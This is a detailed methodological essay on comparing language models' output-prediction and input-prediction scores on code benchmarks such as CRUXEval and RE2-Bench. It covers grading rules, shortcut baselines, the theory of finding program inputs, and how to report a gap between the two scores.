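Some requests produce no reply. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, this happened to 49 of 11,200 requests, 47 of them to GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest reasoning setting. That setting scores 25.2% if the 47 are left out and 24.5% if they are counted as wrong. It would have scored 27.4% if all 47 had been correct. The researchers publish the first two figures, so readers can see that the choice between leaving the requests out and counting them as wrong hardly matters here.

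Liu and colleagues instead repeated a request when an error at the provider produced an empty reply. That is fair if the failure was unrelated to the question. But a model may also return nothing because it ran out of time on a hard question, and repeating or leaving out those requests would inflate its score.

A reply that contains reasoning but no answer should count as wrong, which is how the researchers at Intent Computing and their colleagues counted it. The answer may be missing only because the length limit was too low, though. On one item in Gu and colleagues' paper, neither GPT-3.5 nor Code Llama 34B had finished its answer after 500 tokens, the word fragments that models write in. A published score should therefore come with the length limit and the number of replies that reached it. Intent Computing's team could not report that number because it had no record of why each reply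 ended.

Answers in the wrong format are much more common than missing ones. The same team asked for a small structured record with the answer in a single field, and 1,231 of the 11,151 replies did not follow this format. Of those, 276 still contained a correct answer, and the researchers gave them credit. Marking these wrong would have lowered the overall accuracy from 39.1% to 36.6%.

Strict grading might also have changed the comparison between models. At high reasoning, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B broke the format in about a quarter of their replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 1%. A strict grader partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, which is a different ability from following code.

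A second model can extract the answer when a simple text search fails. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares 26 models on a range of coding tasks, first searches each reply for fixed patterns of text, then uses GPT-4o mini if the search fails or gives an unclear result. This recovers many usable replies, but the second model could also correct the tested model's mistake or introduce its own, so it is worth checking a sample by hand.

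Even with this help, GPT-5 answered only 95.7% of the Python questions correctly, compared with all of the Java ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that formatting explains part of the difference between languages in their results, noting that models often write Python strings and other values in the wrong form.

The prompt can also prevent some of these errors. When an input is an object with several named parts, Liu and colleagues show the model the object's structure with the values left blank, so the model can't fail the item just by guessing the wrong structure.

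### Wording, single answers and tools

Gu and colleagues warn that scores may be very sensitive to the prompt. They found that slight changes in wording could make GPT-4 fail an item it had solved, or solve one it had failed. If these two outcomes are equally common, the average score stays about the same.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o write two paraphrases of the prompt for each task. On input and output prediction, most models kept the same rank with all three wordings, and none moved more than five places. But in a task on finding security flaws, one model ranked ten places lower with one wording than with another. So averaging over several wordings seems less important for execution questions than for some other coding tasks. Paraphrasing is a mild test, though, because it leaves the basic request unchanged. Adding worked examples or letting the model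 reason before it answers can matter much more.

Many evaluations, including Intent Computing, collect only one answer per item. Each item then scores 0 or 1, so a model that would succeed on an item three times in ten can look the same as one that would always succeed. The average over hundreds of items is still a fair estimate of pass@1. Claims about individual items, such as that a model can predict a program's output but cannot find an input for it, are much less reliable.

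Leaving tools on can make the score meaningless, since a model that can run Python doesn't have to follow the code itself. Chat products sometimes run code without being asked, so the tester has to switch tools off rather than just leave them out of the prompt. The tester can check that they are off by adding a few items far too long to follow in writing, such as a loop that scrambles a number many thousands of times. A model that gets these right is very probably running code.

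Intent Computing's team also started a fresh session for every question. This is especially important when a test covers both directions, because the output question contains the stored input. A model that still had that question in its context could copy the input when asked to find one.

### Reports that swap the two tasks

As Gu and colleagues defined CRUXEval's two halves, the model predicts the input in CRUXEval-I and the output in CRUXEval-O. It is easy to misread the letter as what the model is given. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) reverse the definitions in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, where they write that the model predicts the output in CRUXEval-I and the input in CRUXEval-O.

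Their tables label the columns "Input-CoT" and "Output-CoT", where CoT means chain of thought, so it isn't clear whether the scores are swapped too. The instruction-tuned version of the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model scored 75.2% in the input column and 83.4% in the output column. If the columns were swapped, the model was actually about 8 points better at predicting inputs than outputs.

A reader can check this by comparing the scores with those in a paper with clear definitions, using a model whose two scores are far apart. DeepSeek Coder 33B appears in both papers, but its scores differ by only about two or three points and the prompts were different, so it isn't useful here. GPT-4, which is more useful, scored 74.8% on input prediction and 81.9% on output prediction with a chain of thought in Gu and colleagues' tests. Hui and colleagues list its successor GPT-4o at 78.6% in the input column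 and 89.2% in the output column, and GPT-4o mini at 67.5% and 78.4%.

The output column has the higher score each time, so the columns are probably right and only the description is wrong. This is not conclusive, because GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4, and OpenAI's o1-preview shows the opposite pattern in the same table (86.5% and 81.4%).

Gao and colleagues make a similar mistake when they explain how they built their items. They write that they hid the expected output for input prediction and the inputs for output prediction, which would swap the two tasks. The mistake is very likely confined to that sentence, because they define both tasks correctly just before it and later describe the model supplying the inputs in input prediction. Comparing their scores with those in the CRUXEval paper would not confirm this, because Gao and colleagues wrote their own items.

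The most reliable way to identify the task is to find the `??` in one complete prompt. If it is inside the parentheses of the call to `f`, the task is input prediction, even if it is labeled differently in the table.

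## Why finding an input can be easier or harder than predicting an output

An output question has one right answer, which a solver can always reach by starting from the given input and carrying out each statement until the program returns. An input question may have one right answer, several or infinitely many, and there is no fixed procedure for finding one. A solver can work backwards from the return statement, try inputs and simulate each one, or notice something about the program that makes an answer obvious.

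The two questions are therefore hard for different reasons. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) paired a forward task with a backward one, in which the model must change an input so that the run reaches a chosen branch. They expect the forward task to get harder as the trace gets longer and the changes to the program state get more complex, and the backward task to get harder as the branching gets more complex and the new run departs further from the original.

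### Three programs run backwards

The sample function with the two `rstrip` lines returns "xxxxaa" exactly when the input is "xxxxaa" followed by one or more e's and then any number of a's, including none. The a's after the e's don't affect the output because the first line strips them.

Infinitely many inputs work, but a random guess would almost never find one. Of the roughly 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, only "xxxxaaee" and "xxxxaaea" work.

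Gu and colleagues print a function whose target output has exactly one preimage. With its variables renamed, it is:

```python
def f(word):
    result = ""
    for c in word:
        result += c + c.lower()
    return result
```

The function writes each character of the input, followed by the same character in lower case. The task is to find an input that makes it return "llaallaakk". The input must be every other character of that output, starting with the first, which gives "lalak". GPT-4 answered "LAK", which produces "LlAaKk". Only one answer is right, so a lucky guess is unlikely, but the question still isn't hard, since the input can be read directly from the output.

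Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme case of inputs being harder to find than outputs. A hash function turns a text of any length into a value of fixed length, and its designers try to make it infeasible to find any text that gives a chosen value. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256-bit values. A computer can calculate the value for a given text almost instantly, but if the design works as intended, finding a text that gives a chosen value takes around 2²⁵⁶ tries. An enormous number of texts produce a typical value, because there are far more possible texts than values, but this doesn't make one easier to find.

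CRUXEval bans imports, so its items can't use Python's hash library. A language model without tools would also struggle to predict a SHA-256 hash, since computing one takes thousands of small operations. Factoring is a clearer example of a problem where an input is harder to find than to check. In one puzzle by Schuster and colleagues, the task is to find a factor of a 60-digit number. A single division is enough to check a candidate, but finding a factor requires a specialised algorithm.

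The number of preimages is thus a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on what share of the inputs a solver might try would work, and on whether the program's structure shows how to work backward from the output.

### Why there is no general method

The theory of the backward question is older than most programming languages. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. A machine can carry out the test, so solving any such problem amounts to finding an input for which a machine gives a certain output. In McCarthy's notation, f_m(n) is the result of running the m-th Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, on the number n. The task is to compute a number g(m, r) for which

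f_m(g(m, r)) = r

This is input prediction, with m as the program and r as the output.

A searcher can always find a preimage, if one exists, by trying every input. Some runs may never finish, so the searcher gives each input a limited number of steps and keeps returning to unfinished runs with a higher limit. But if no preimage exists, the search goes on forever, and no general procedure can determine for every program and output whether a preimage exists.

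No procedure can always decide whether some input makes a program return a given output, even if the program finishes on every input. To see this, take any program Q and build a program P that, given a number x, runs Q for x steps and returns True if Q has finished by then and False if not. P always finishes, and it returns True for some x exactly when Q eventually finishes. A procedure that could always decide whether some input makes P return True could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

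Every benchmark item has at least one input that produces the given output, so trying every input would eventually find one, but it could take an extremely long time. McCarthy compared this method to looking for a mathematical proof by going through all possible English essays. To do better, a solver has to use the structure of the program. Even then, no method is fastest on every problem, since a machine that always guesses the same constant is fastest whenever that constant is correct.

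Limiting input size and running time makes the search finite, but not easy. Schuster and colleagues point out that their puzzles are then NP-complete, which means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be rewritten as such a puzzle. A fast method for all these puzzles would therefore solve all those problems quickly, but nobody knows of such a method. Another of their puzzles is to find a new cycle in the process that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n by 3n + 1. When they published it in 2021, mathematicians didn't know whether a solution existed.

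### Symbolic execution

The standard systematic way to find inputs is symbolic execution, which King (1976) presented in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* as a way to test programs. It runs a program on symbols that stand for any value instead of on particular numbers. For each path through the program, it keeps a path condition, which lists what must be true of the inputs for the program to follow that path. When a branch could go either way, it follows both and adds the matching requirement to each path condition.

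One of King's examples raises a number to a power. In Python it would be:

```python
def power(x, y):
    z = 1
    j = 1
    while y >= j:
        z = z * x
        j = j + 1
    return z
```

To find whole numbers for which this returns 8, one can add the requirement that the returned value equals 8 and solve for x on each path:

| Passes through the loop | Path condition | Returned value | Solution for 8 |
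|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y < 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | y = 1 | x | x = 8 |
| 2 | y = 2 | x² | none |
| 3 | y = 3 | x³ | x = 2 |

So `power(8, 1)` and `power(2, 3)` both work. A person can see that there are no other solutions, because after three passes even the powers of 2 are too large. A simple symbolic executor can't detect this and would go on to try four passes, five passes and so on without end.

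Path conditions also show why some outputs have many preimages. As *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) explains, any input that satisfies a path's condition follows that path, so one symbolic run can represent many ordinary runs. Every pair with y below 1 follows the first path in the table. The output 1 therefore has infinitely many preimages on that path alone, while 8 has only two in total.

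King acknowledged that for most programs the tree of paths is infinite, and that deciding which branches are possible requires theorem proving that no machine can do in general. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) adds that the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches. Thirty independent two-way branches give more than a billion paths. According to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), solving the path conditions is still the main bottleneck, and many tools reduce the work by running the program on actual inputs to guide the search.

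Language models can attempt the solving step themselves. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested whether models could find an input that makes a Python program follow a given path. Ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models on paths with fewer than 10 branch conditions. On paths with more than 50, both kinds scored below 40% at most path lengths. Reasoning models could simulate the program on a candidate input and try again if the run left the given path. Finding an input may thus involve simulating the program several times, and an error in one simulation can make the model reject a correct input.

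### Programs that are easy in only one direction

A test's author can make either direction as hard as they like. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, the paper that introduced the benchmark RoundTripCodeEval, show how. Take any calculation A, however difficult, and define

B(x) = (x, A(x))

Suppose program B returns a pair containing its input and the result of running program A on that input. Predicting B's output is at least as hard as carrying out A, but finding an input from the output is trivial because the output contains it. If A is SHA-256, a model that cannot predict the output can still find the input by copying the first item in the pair.

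Maveli and colleagues use C(x, z) = x as an example of the opposite case, where finding the input is harder than predicting the output. C undoes B by discarding the second value, which is trivial to do. Inverting C requires recovering the discarded value, A(x), which is as hard as computing A.

Under CRUXEval's rules this bare version would not be hard at all, because any preimage counts and C(x, z) returns x whatever z is. The program also has to check that z is right. Maveli and colleagues add such a check in their example with the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about two lists of strings. The solver must pick a sequence of positions, with repeats allowed, so that joining the strings at those positions gives the same text from both lists. A program that checks a solution could look like this:

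```python
def c(first, second, picks):
    left = "".join(first[i] for i in picks)
    right = "".join(second[i] for i in picks)
    if picks and left == right:
        return first, second
    return None
```

Suppose the required output is the pair of lists `["a", "ab", "bba"]` and `["baa", "aa", "bb"]`. The first two arguments can be copied from the output, but the third has to be a sequence of indices that produces the same string from both lists. Here `[2, 1, 2, 0]` works, because joining the strings at those indices gives "bbaabbbaa" for each list. This takes a few seconds to check, but no procedure can always decide whether a solution exists for arbitrary lists.

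### Answers that skip the code

The functions in CRUXEval are far simpler than this, and the more common problem is that an input question can be too easy. The solver can often submit the required output as the input.

Copying the output as the input always works when a function takes one argument and running it again on its own output changes nothing, as with functions that sort a list or remove all the spaces from a text. If y is an output of such a function, then P(y) = y, so y is also an input that produces y. With the `rstrip` function, copying works for the output "xxxx" but fails for "xxxxaa", because a second run would shorten it.

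Copying the required output as the input also fails on a function from Gu and colleagues that moves the first 0 in a list to the front and then the first 1 to the end. The required output was `[0, 0, 1, 0, 1]`, and GPT-4 submitted the same list, which the function turns into `[0, 0, 0, 1, 1]`. Only three lists of whole numbers are correct inputs: `[0, 1, 0, 1, 0]`, `[1, 0, 0, 1, 0]` and `[0, 0, 1, 1, 0]`.

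A solver can also choose an input that makes the function return early. Another of Gu and colleagues' functions returns any text made up only of digits unchanged, and returns "true" or "false" for everything else. The required output is "133476815", so the only correct input is that same text, and the solver needs to read only the first two lines of the function. GPT-4 gave the same digits in the wrong order. Early returns can be harder to trigger than this, because they often depend on very specific conditions, as Hasanov and colleagues note.

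Sometimes a model can find an input by using only the function's last branch. For example, one function does something complicated to texts that contain a capital A and sorts the characters of all other texts. The required output was twelve different characters in sorted order, with no A. Any of the 479,001,600 possible orders of these characters is a correct input, and GPT-4 found one by reasoning from the last line, without having to work out what the complicated branch does.

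*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case from CRUXEval. The function takes a text and a string of rules. It reverses the text for "@", capitalizes it for "~", and for any other character, removes that character from the end of the text if it is there. The required output is "HI~". The text "HI~" with an empty string of rules is a correct input because the loop over the rules never runs. GPT-4o first chose rules that gave "~IH". Given false comments suggesting that most of the code had no effect, it chose rules that triggered no branch and got the item right.

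Lam and colleagues conclude that input prediction may not measure reasoning reliably, because a model can answer correctly without considering the underlying logic. This slightly undervalues the shortcut. The question asks for any input that works, and a solver who sees why an empty loop leaves the text unchanged has understood something true about the program. However, the answer doesn't show that the solver knows what "@" does.

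A model can fail to find a correct input even when almost any input would work. One function takes a number called `length` and a text, and returns the text reversed if it has that length and False otherwise. GPT-4 had to find an input that makes the function return False. It answered `f(5, "Hello")`, which fails because "Hello" has five letters. It may have written a typical-looking call, in which `length` matches the text, without checking what the function would return.

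### Two controls an evaluator can run

An evaluator can count the items that can be solved by copying by submitting each item's required output as its input and grading the answers as usual. Functions with several arguments need a rule fixed in advance, because varying the rule from item to item would turn the baseline into a search. For example, the rule could be to put the output in each position in turn and fill the others with an empty string, an empty list or zero, depending on their type.

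A random-input baseline measures how often guessing would succeed. The evaluator draws many inputs of the right types, runs the program on each and records the share that gives the required output. The average of this share over all items is the pass@1 score of a solver that guesses this way.

For the function that moves a 0 and a 1, three of the 32 lists of five zeros and ones are correct. A random guess from the 32 succeeds about 9% of the time, and at least one of five guesses succeeds about 39% of the time. In the example with "Hello", if the text has five letters and the number is drawn from 1 to 100, a guess succeeds 99% of the time. For "lalak", a guess succeeds about once in 12 million tries, even if the solver knows that the answer has five lower-case letters.

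These figures depend heavily on how the evaluator samples the inputs. If the inputs are random letters, guessing appears unlikely to work on almost any string function, but a model guesses far more sensibly than that. The CRUXEval recipe is a better source because it produces several inputs for each function. A benchmark builder who follows it can check, with almost no extra work, how often a function's other inputs give the same output.

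Neither control seems to have been published for CRUXEval's input questions, but researchers have used related checks on similar tasks. Schuster and colleagues automatically tested whether simple guesses, such as small integers and common strings, solved their puzzles. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022) classifies a puzzle that takes an integer as trivial if any integer from −10 to 100 solves it, and does the same for every puzzle whose input is a single True or False, because a solver can try both.

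*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) includes a random-search baseline for a related task, finding an input on which a faulty program gives the wrong answer. A model writes a random input generator and a slow but simple solution to the same problem, and the search runs the faulty program and the slow solution on generated inputs until their outputs differ. This baseline is stronger than blind guessing because the model chooses what kind of inputs to generate.

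### What a gap between the two scores could mean

The directional gap is a model's output-prediction score minus its input-prediction score on the same programs. Theory doesn't determine its sign. The same model would have a large negative gap on a test full of programs like B, which include their input in the output, and a large positive gap on a test full of programs like the Post correspondence checker.

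On ordinary functions, a model may score higher on predicting outputs than on finding inputs because it follows code well but searches poorly for inputs. The gap could also arise because few inputs produce the required outputs, or because the model had too little room to try and check several candidates. In that last case, the gap would depend on the reasoning setting, since a model that simulates code well can find more correct inputs when it has room to try more candidates.

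A negative gap, where a model scores higher on input prediction than on output prediction, could reflect either understanding or shortcuts. Gu and colleagues suggest that input prediction requires a higher-level understanding of what a function does, while output prediction tests step-by-step execution. A model might grasp a function's purpose but lose track of a long string while simulating it. It might also have found inputs by copying the given outputs and avoiding the difficult branches.

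A model can score the same on both tasks even if it is better at working out outputs than inputs. Suppose it can work out 60 of 100 outputs but an input for only 45 of the same programs. If copying the output solves another 15 input questions, both scores are 60. Running the copy baseline would show which questions can be solved this way, and the evaluator could then recalculate the gap between the scores without them. The evaluator should do the same for the output questions, because a model can answer some of them by guessing between True and False or copying from the input.

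## How to compare scores in the two directions

Gu and colleagues tested twenty models on both halves of CRUXEval, and neither direction was harder for all of them. The table shows pass@1 scores for six of the models, as percentages, and the gap (output score minus input score) in percentage points.

| Model | Input | Output | Gap | Input, with chain of thought | Output, with chain of thought | Gap |
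|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 13.9 | 23.3 | +9.4 | – | – | – |
| Phind v2 | 47.9 | 38.3 | −9.6 | – | – | – |
| Code Llama 13B | 39.0 | 38.4 | −0.6 | 39.1 | 39.3 | +0.2 |
| Code Llama 34B | 46.5 | 41.1 | −5.4 | 50.4 | 46.0 | −4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2 | 50.0 | +0.8 | 49.1 | 63.3 | +14.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 63.4 | −3.7 | 74.8 | 81.9 | +7.1 |

These are scores of models from 2023, and newer models do much better.

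Without a chain of thought, 13 of the 20 models did better at finding inputs and 7 at predicting outputs, but most of the gaps are too small to interpret. If the errors in the two directions are independent, a gap must exceed about 4.2 points to be significant, the same threshold as for comparing two separate models. Only five gaps are that large. Phi-1 and the smaller instruction-tuned DeepSeek Coder were better at predicting outputs, while Phind v2, Code Llama 34B and Mistral 7B were better at finding inputs. GPT-4's gap of −3.7 points is slightly too small to be significant.

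Even a significant gap between the two scores may have little to do with how well a model follows code. Phind v2 had its own prompt for output prediction, which may explain part of its gap of −9.6. Phi-1's gap of +9.4 may come from easy output questions. Its successor, phi-1.5, could have got about 40% of its correct outputs in Xu and colleagues' tests mostly by copying from the input.

The gap also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On pass@5, 18 of the twenty models did better at finding inputs. GPT-4's gap went from −3.7 to −8.1 without a chain of thought, and from +7.1 to +2.3 with one. Gu and colleagues found that models vary their answers more on input questions, so extra attempts tend to help more there. (The higher temperature for pass@5 may also play a part.)

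### Why written steps help output prediction more

A chain of thought raised GPT-4's output score by 18.5 points and its input score by 7.7. It raised GPT-3.5's output score by 13.3 points but lowered its input score by 0.1. Gu and colleagues find the larger gain in output scores intuitive, because predicting an output only requires executing the program step by step, while finding an input takes harder reasoning.

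In the forward direction, the program determines what to write next. Each line of the chain of thought can record the state after one statement, and the following line depends only on that state and the next statement. A model that reliably executes single statements can reach the answer this way, even if it could not execute the whole program at once.

Working backwards from an output to an input involves choices. For example, the function from the previous section moves the first 0 in a list to the front and then the first 1 to the end. Predicting its output takes two moves. To find an input for `[0, 0, 1, 0, 1]`, a solver working backwards has to decide where the final 1 was before the function moved it. There are three places to try, but the front of the list is wrong because the function had just put a 0 there. If the solver tries the front first, writing down its steps helps only if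 it notices the mistake and goes back.

GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation. With a chain of thought, its input score stayed at about 49% on pass@1 but rose from 66.5% to 76.3% on pass@5. Reasoning seems to have helped it find correct inputs for more items, but not reliably enough to raise its score for a single attempt.

Writing out reasoning steps can also introduce mistakes. One function replaces each run of five 7s in a phone number with "seg". Given "7747777722", GPT-4 was correct when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it wrote that the number contains no run of five 7s and returned it unchanged. Reasoning rarely made GPT-4 miss an item it had answered correctly without it, but this happened often with GPT-3.5 and the Code Llama models, on both output and input prediction. GPT-3.5's score on input prediction therefore changed by only −0.1 because its gains and losses nearly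 cancelled out.

More reasoning doesn't always lead to higher scores on outputs than on inputs. In the table by Hui and colleagues, the reasoning model o1-preview scored about 5 points higher on inputs than on outputs, assuming the columns are labelled correctly.

### Do both scores measure the same ability?

Models that are good at predicting outputs are usually good at finding inputs too. Across the twenty models tested without a chain of thought, the correlation between the published input and output scores is about 0.94. It is still about 0.83 after excluding GPT-4 and the two Phi models, which have the most extreme scores. Gu and colleagues suggest that abilities at quite different coding tasks may be closely related.

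A correlation between the two scores across models is weak evidence that both tasks draw on one specific ability, such as keeping track of program state, because larger models with more training tend to be better at almost everything. Similarly, older children read and run faster than younger ones, even though reading and running are different skills.

Specialised training can also break the pattern. *CodeReasoner* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model, trained to reason about code, that is worse than GPT-4o at predicting outputs but significantly better at finding inputs.

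Comparing items gives a very different result from comparing models. Gu and colleagues plotted each item's output score against its input score and found little to no correlation, so one can hardly predict whether models will find an input for a function from how often they predict its output correctly.

An item's difficulty seems to depend on different things in the two directions. A long run makes an output hard to predict, for example, but the input question may still be easy if the solver can copy the output or avoid the difficult branch. Random variation in the answers probably doesn't explain the difference, because difficulty is fairly stable within one direction. Different models tend to struggle with the same items, and the correlation is strong between related models.

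However, GPT-4's worst failures overlap. With a chain of thought, it failed all ten attempts on 54 output questions and 65 input questions, and 22 programs were on both lists. If the failures were unrelated, about 4.4 programs (54 × 65 / 800) would be on both. The paper's wording is slightly unclear about whether the 54 and 65 include the 22. If they don't, the totals are 76 and 87, and the expected overlap is about 8.3. Either way, 22 is far more than we would expect by chance.

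Two of these programs show how one misreading can cause both failures. The first is:

```python
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)
```

This function removes `s` from the start of `prefix`. When `prefix` is "hymi" and `s` is "hymifulhxhzpnyihyf", it returns "hymi", because "hymi" does not start with `s`. GPT-4 predicted "fulhxhzpnyihyf", which is what remains after removing "hymi" from `s`. When it had to find an input that returns "hymi", one of its answers was `f("p", "phymi")`. Both answers would be correct if the function removed `prefix` from the start of `s`.

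The other program reverses a list, then reverses everything except the first and last elements, and continues inwards. For `[16, 14, 12, 7, 9, 11]` it returns `[11, 14, 7, 12, 9, 16]`. GPT-4 predicted `[11, 9, 7, 12, 14, 16]`, the list after the first reversal. One of its two printed inputs, `[16, 9, 12, 7, 14, 11]`, would be correct if the function stopped there. For each program, GPT-4's answers in the two directions fit the same wrong reading of the code, unlike its answers about the function with the two `rstrip` lines.

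The overlap is compatible with the near-zero correlation across all items. The 22 programs are less than 3% of the benchmark, and even among GPT-4's complete failures, the correlation between the two directions is only about 0.2 to 0.3. The most plausible explanation is that both tasks require the model to interpret the program correctly, so a serious misreading makes both answers wrong. When the interpretation is right, other factors determine whether each answer is correct.

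Combining the two scores into one is risky because it can hide differences between models. Gao and colleagues pool both directions in their main comparison, where GPT-4o scored 57.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 57.6%. In a separate test that drew on the same collection of problems but asked only for outputs, GPT-4o scored 73.1% and Claude 85.6%. The conditions may have differed, but these results suggest that Claude was much better than GPT-4o at predicting outputs and much worse at finding inputs.

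### RE2-Bench: both directions on real code

CRUXEval's results may not carry over to ordinary software. RE2-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in December 2025, tests both output prediction and input prediction on code from real repositories.

Liu and colleagues ran the test suites of 15 popular Python projects and of the projects in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. They recorded the inputs and outputs of 8,603 methods (functions that belong to a class or module). They removed duplicate runs, methods without arguments or return values, and methods with objects that refer back to themselves. This left 3,129 methods, to which they added 1,450 problems from four older benchmarks, including CRUXEval and HumanEval. Each question contains the method and any other methods it calls during the run.

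Real methods often take and return objects, which are hard to show to a model because printing an object may give only its memory address. Liu and colleagues therefore serialised the objects (turned them into text). Their program repeatedly breaks an object into parts until only simple values such as numbers and strings remain, then writes these out as a structure of named fields. When a model has to predict an object, the prompt includes this structure with the values left blank.

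To sort the problems by difficulty, they measured nine properties of the code:

- the number of independent paths through it
- conditions made up of several parts
- the depth of nested loops and branches
- complex structures such as recursion and list comprehensions
- calls to outside libraries
- dependencies between classes
- dependencies within a class
- variables that hold simple values
- variables that hold complex values

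Liu and colleagues rated a problem low on a measure if it was in the bottom quarter and high if it was in the top quarter. They kept a problem only if at least six of the nine measures agreed, and they also dropped borderline cases. The full benchmark has 600 low- and 600 high-complexity problems, and the experiments used 250 of each. No problem from the older benchmarks qualified as high-complexity.

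The table shows average scores over ten tested settings. Five are models with reasoning on or set to high: CWM, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The other five are their counterparts with reasoning off, set to low or, for CWM, without the later training. Under strict scoring, an answer counts only if it is completely right, and any input that works counts as right, such as the "54 3" in the candle program.

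| Problems | Strict, input | Strict, output | Partial credit, input | Partial credit, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 65.6 | 72.3 | 77.9 | 73.7 |
| High complexity | 28.2 | 36.1 | 60.8 | 40.2 |
| All 500 | 46.9 | 54.2 | 69.3 | 57.0 |

On the strict score, predicting outputs was easier than finding inputs in all ten settings. The gap ranged from about 4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to more than 10 for CWM. Liu and colleagues collected one answer per question and reported no confidence intervals. With 500 items, the standard error of one model's gap is about 3 points if the two directions are independent, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. Ten positive gaps are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than ten independent results, because they all come from the same problems.

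The overall averages of 46.9% and 54.2% also depend on how the problems were chosen. Half of the problems are simple, half are complex, and none are in between. A random sample of methods from real repositories could give quite different scores.

Liu and colleagues think finding inputs is harder because it requires reasoning in both directions, while predicting outputs requires only forward reasoning. Some of their other results support this. Loops and conditions, compared with straight-line code, added more difficulty to finding inputs than to predicting outputs. The output problems that models solved also had longer chains of method calls, on average, than the input problems they solved.

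*CodeSense* (2025), another benchmark of real-world code, also suggests that models are weak at finding inputs. The best model in its tests, Claude 3.5, found a correct input for only about 12% of small functions, and models did poorly at this task for functions of every size.

Reasoning settings changed the gap much less in RE2-Bench than chain of thought did in CRUXEval. Turning reasoning on widened the gap from 4.2 to 5.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, and a higher reasoning setting widened it from 6.0 to 7.4 for GPT-5 mini. The effect was probably small because RE2-Bench's prompts asked for step-by-step execution and included a worked example, so even models with reasoning off could write out their steps.

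When Liu and colleagues removed these instructions and the worked reasoning, the average output score of the five reasoning models fell from 56.8% to 51.2%, while the input score fell only from 49.1% to 47.6%. This agrees with CRUXEval, but nearly all of the drop in output scores came from two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 57.0% to 41.7% and CWM from 51.8% to 42.0%. Both lost more points on the low-complexity problems, which would be surprising if the drops came from errors in tracing long runs. Formatting problems in the answers may partly explain the drops.

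### How partial credit reverses the order

With partial credit, finding inputs looks easier than predicting outputs by about 12 points overall and about 21 points on the high-complexity problems. The models' answers are the same, so the scoring rule causes the whole reversal.

For an answer with m fields, the partial score is

partial score = (number of fields that match the stored answer) / m

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a Django method that takes a widget object. The serialised widget has seven fields, five of which are True or False. A model scores 1/7, or 0.14, for getting one field right and 0.86 for getting six right. On the strict score, it gets zero in both cases unless its input still produces the required output.

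Under this rule, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands more of the program. The code of this method uses the widget only to check its type and to pass it to a parent class. In the stored widget, the five True-or-False fields all have the default values set in the widget's class. A model that fills in those defaults scores 5/7, or 0.71, without working out anything about the method.

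Partial credit raised the average output score by only 2.8 points, compared with 22.4 for inputs, which suggests that outputs usually had fewer fields or fields that were harder to guess. If a method returns a single number or string, for example, m is 1 and the partial score equals the strict score.

Partial credit also works better for predicting outputs than for finding inputs. A predicted field that matches the stored output is correct, but the stored input is just one example of an input that works. A wrong input that matches it in six of seven fields may be no closer to working than one that matches it in none, if the seventh field decides which branch the program takes.

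The partial score depends heavily on the blank structure in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the five reasoning models' average partial score for high-complexity inputs fell from 62.6% to 39.2%. The strict score fell much less, from 30.1% to 21.2%. The structure is a reasonable aid, but it makes partial credit much easier to earn, so the strict score is better for comparing the two directions.

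### How to report a gap

The comparison should use the same programs in both directions. If an item is unusable in one direction, for example because the grader can't run the predicted input, it should be dropped from both. Otherwise, the gap between the scores partly reflects the difference in programs.

The gap between a model's output and input scores is best reported with a paired interval. The difference for each item is the share of correct output answers minus the share of correct input answers. The gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. Wang recommends this kind of calculation for comparing two models, and it works equally well for comparing one model's two directions.

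With one answer per question, it is enough to count the items that the model solved in only one direction. If it solved a programs only forward and b only backward, out of N, then

gap = (a − b) / N

SE = √(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

Suppose a model solves 100 of 500 programs only forward and 60 only backward. The gap is 8 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. Wang shows that resampling the programs with the bootstrap gives the same answer. The sign test also gives the same answer, apart from a slight approximation. It computes how often a fair coin would split the 160 programs solved in only one direction at least this unevenly.

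Pairing scores by item probably reduces noise much less in a comparison between the two directions than in one between two similar models, because an item's difficulty in one direction is a poor predictor of its difficulty in the other. A benchmark large enough to detect a 3-point gap between two models may therefore be too small to detect a 3-point gap between directions.

**A comparison should state the reasoning setting and the number of attempts.** GPT-4's gap on CRUXEval was −3.7 or +7.1, depending on whether it could write out its reasoning. With five attempts, the gap was −8.1 or +2.3. It is best to report pass@1 at two or more reasoning settings, and to compare the two directions under the same setting and length limit.

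A comparison should include the copying and guessing baselines from the previous section for both directions. It should also include the gap between the two scores, recalculated without the programs that these baselines solve easily.

A comparison of scores in the two directions should describe the grading rule, including whether the grader ran the predicted inputs or compared them with the stored ones. If the grader gives partial credit, the comparison should report it separately and give the average number of fields in the inputs and in the outputs.

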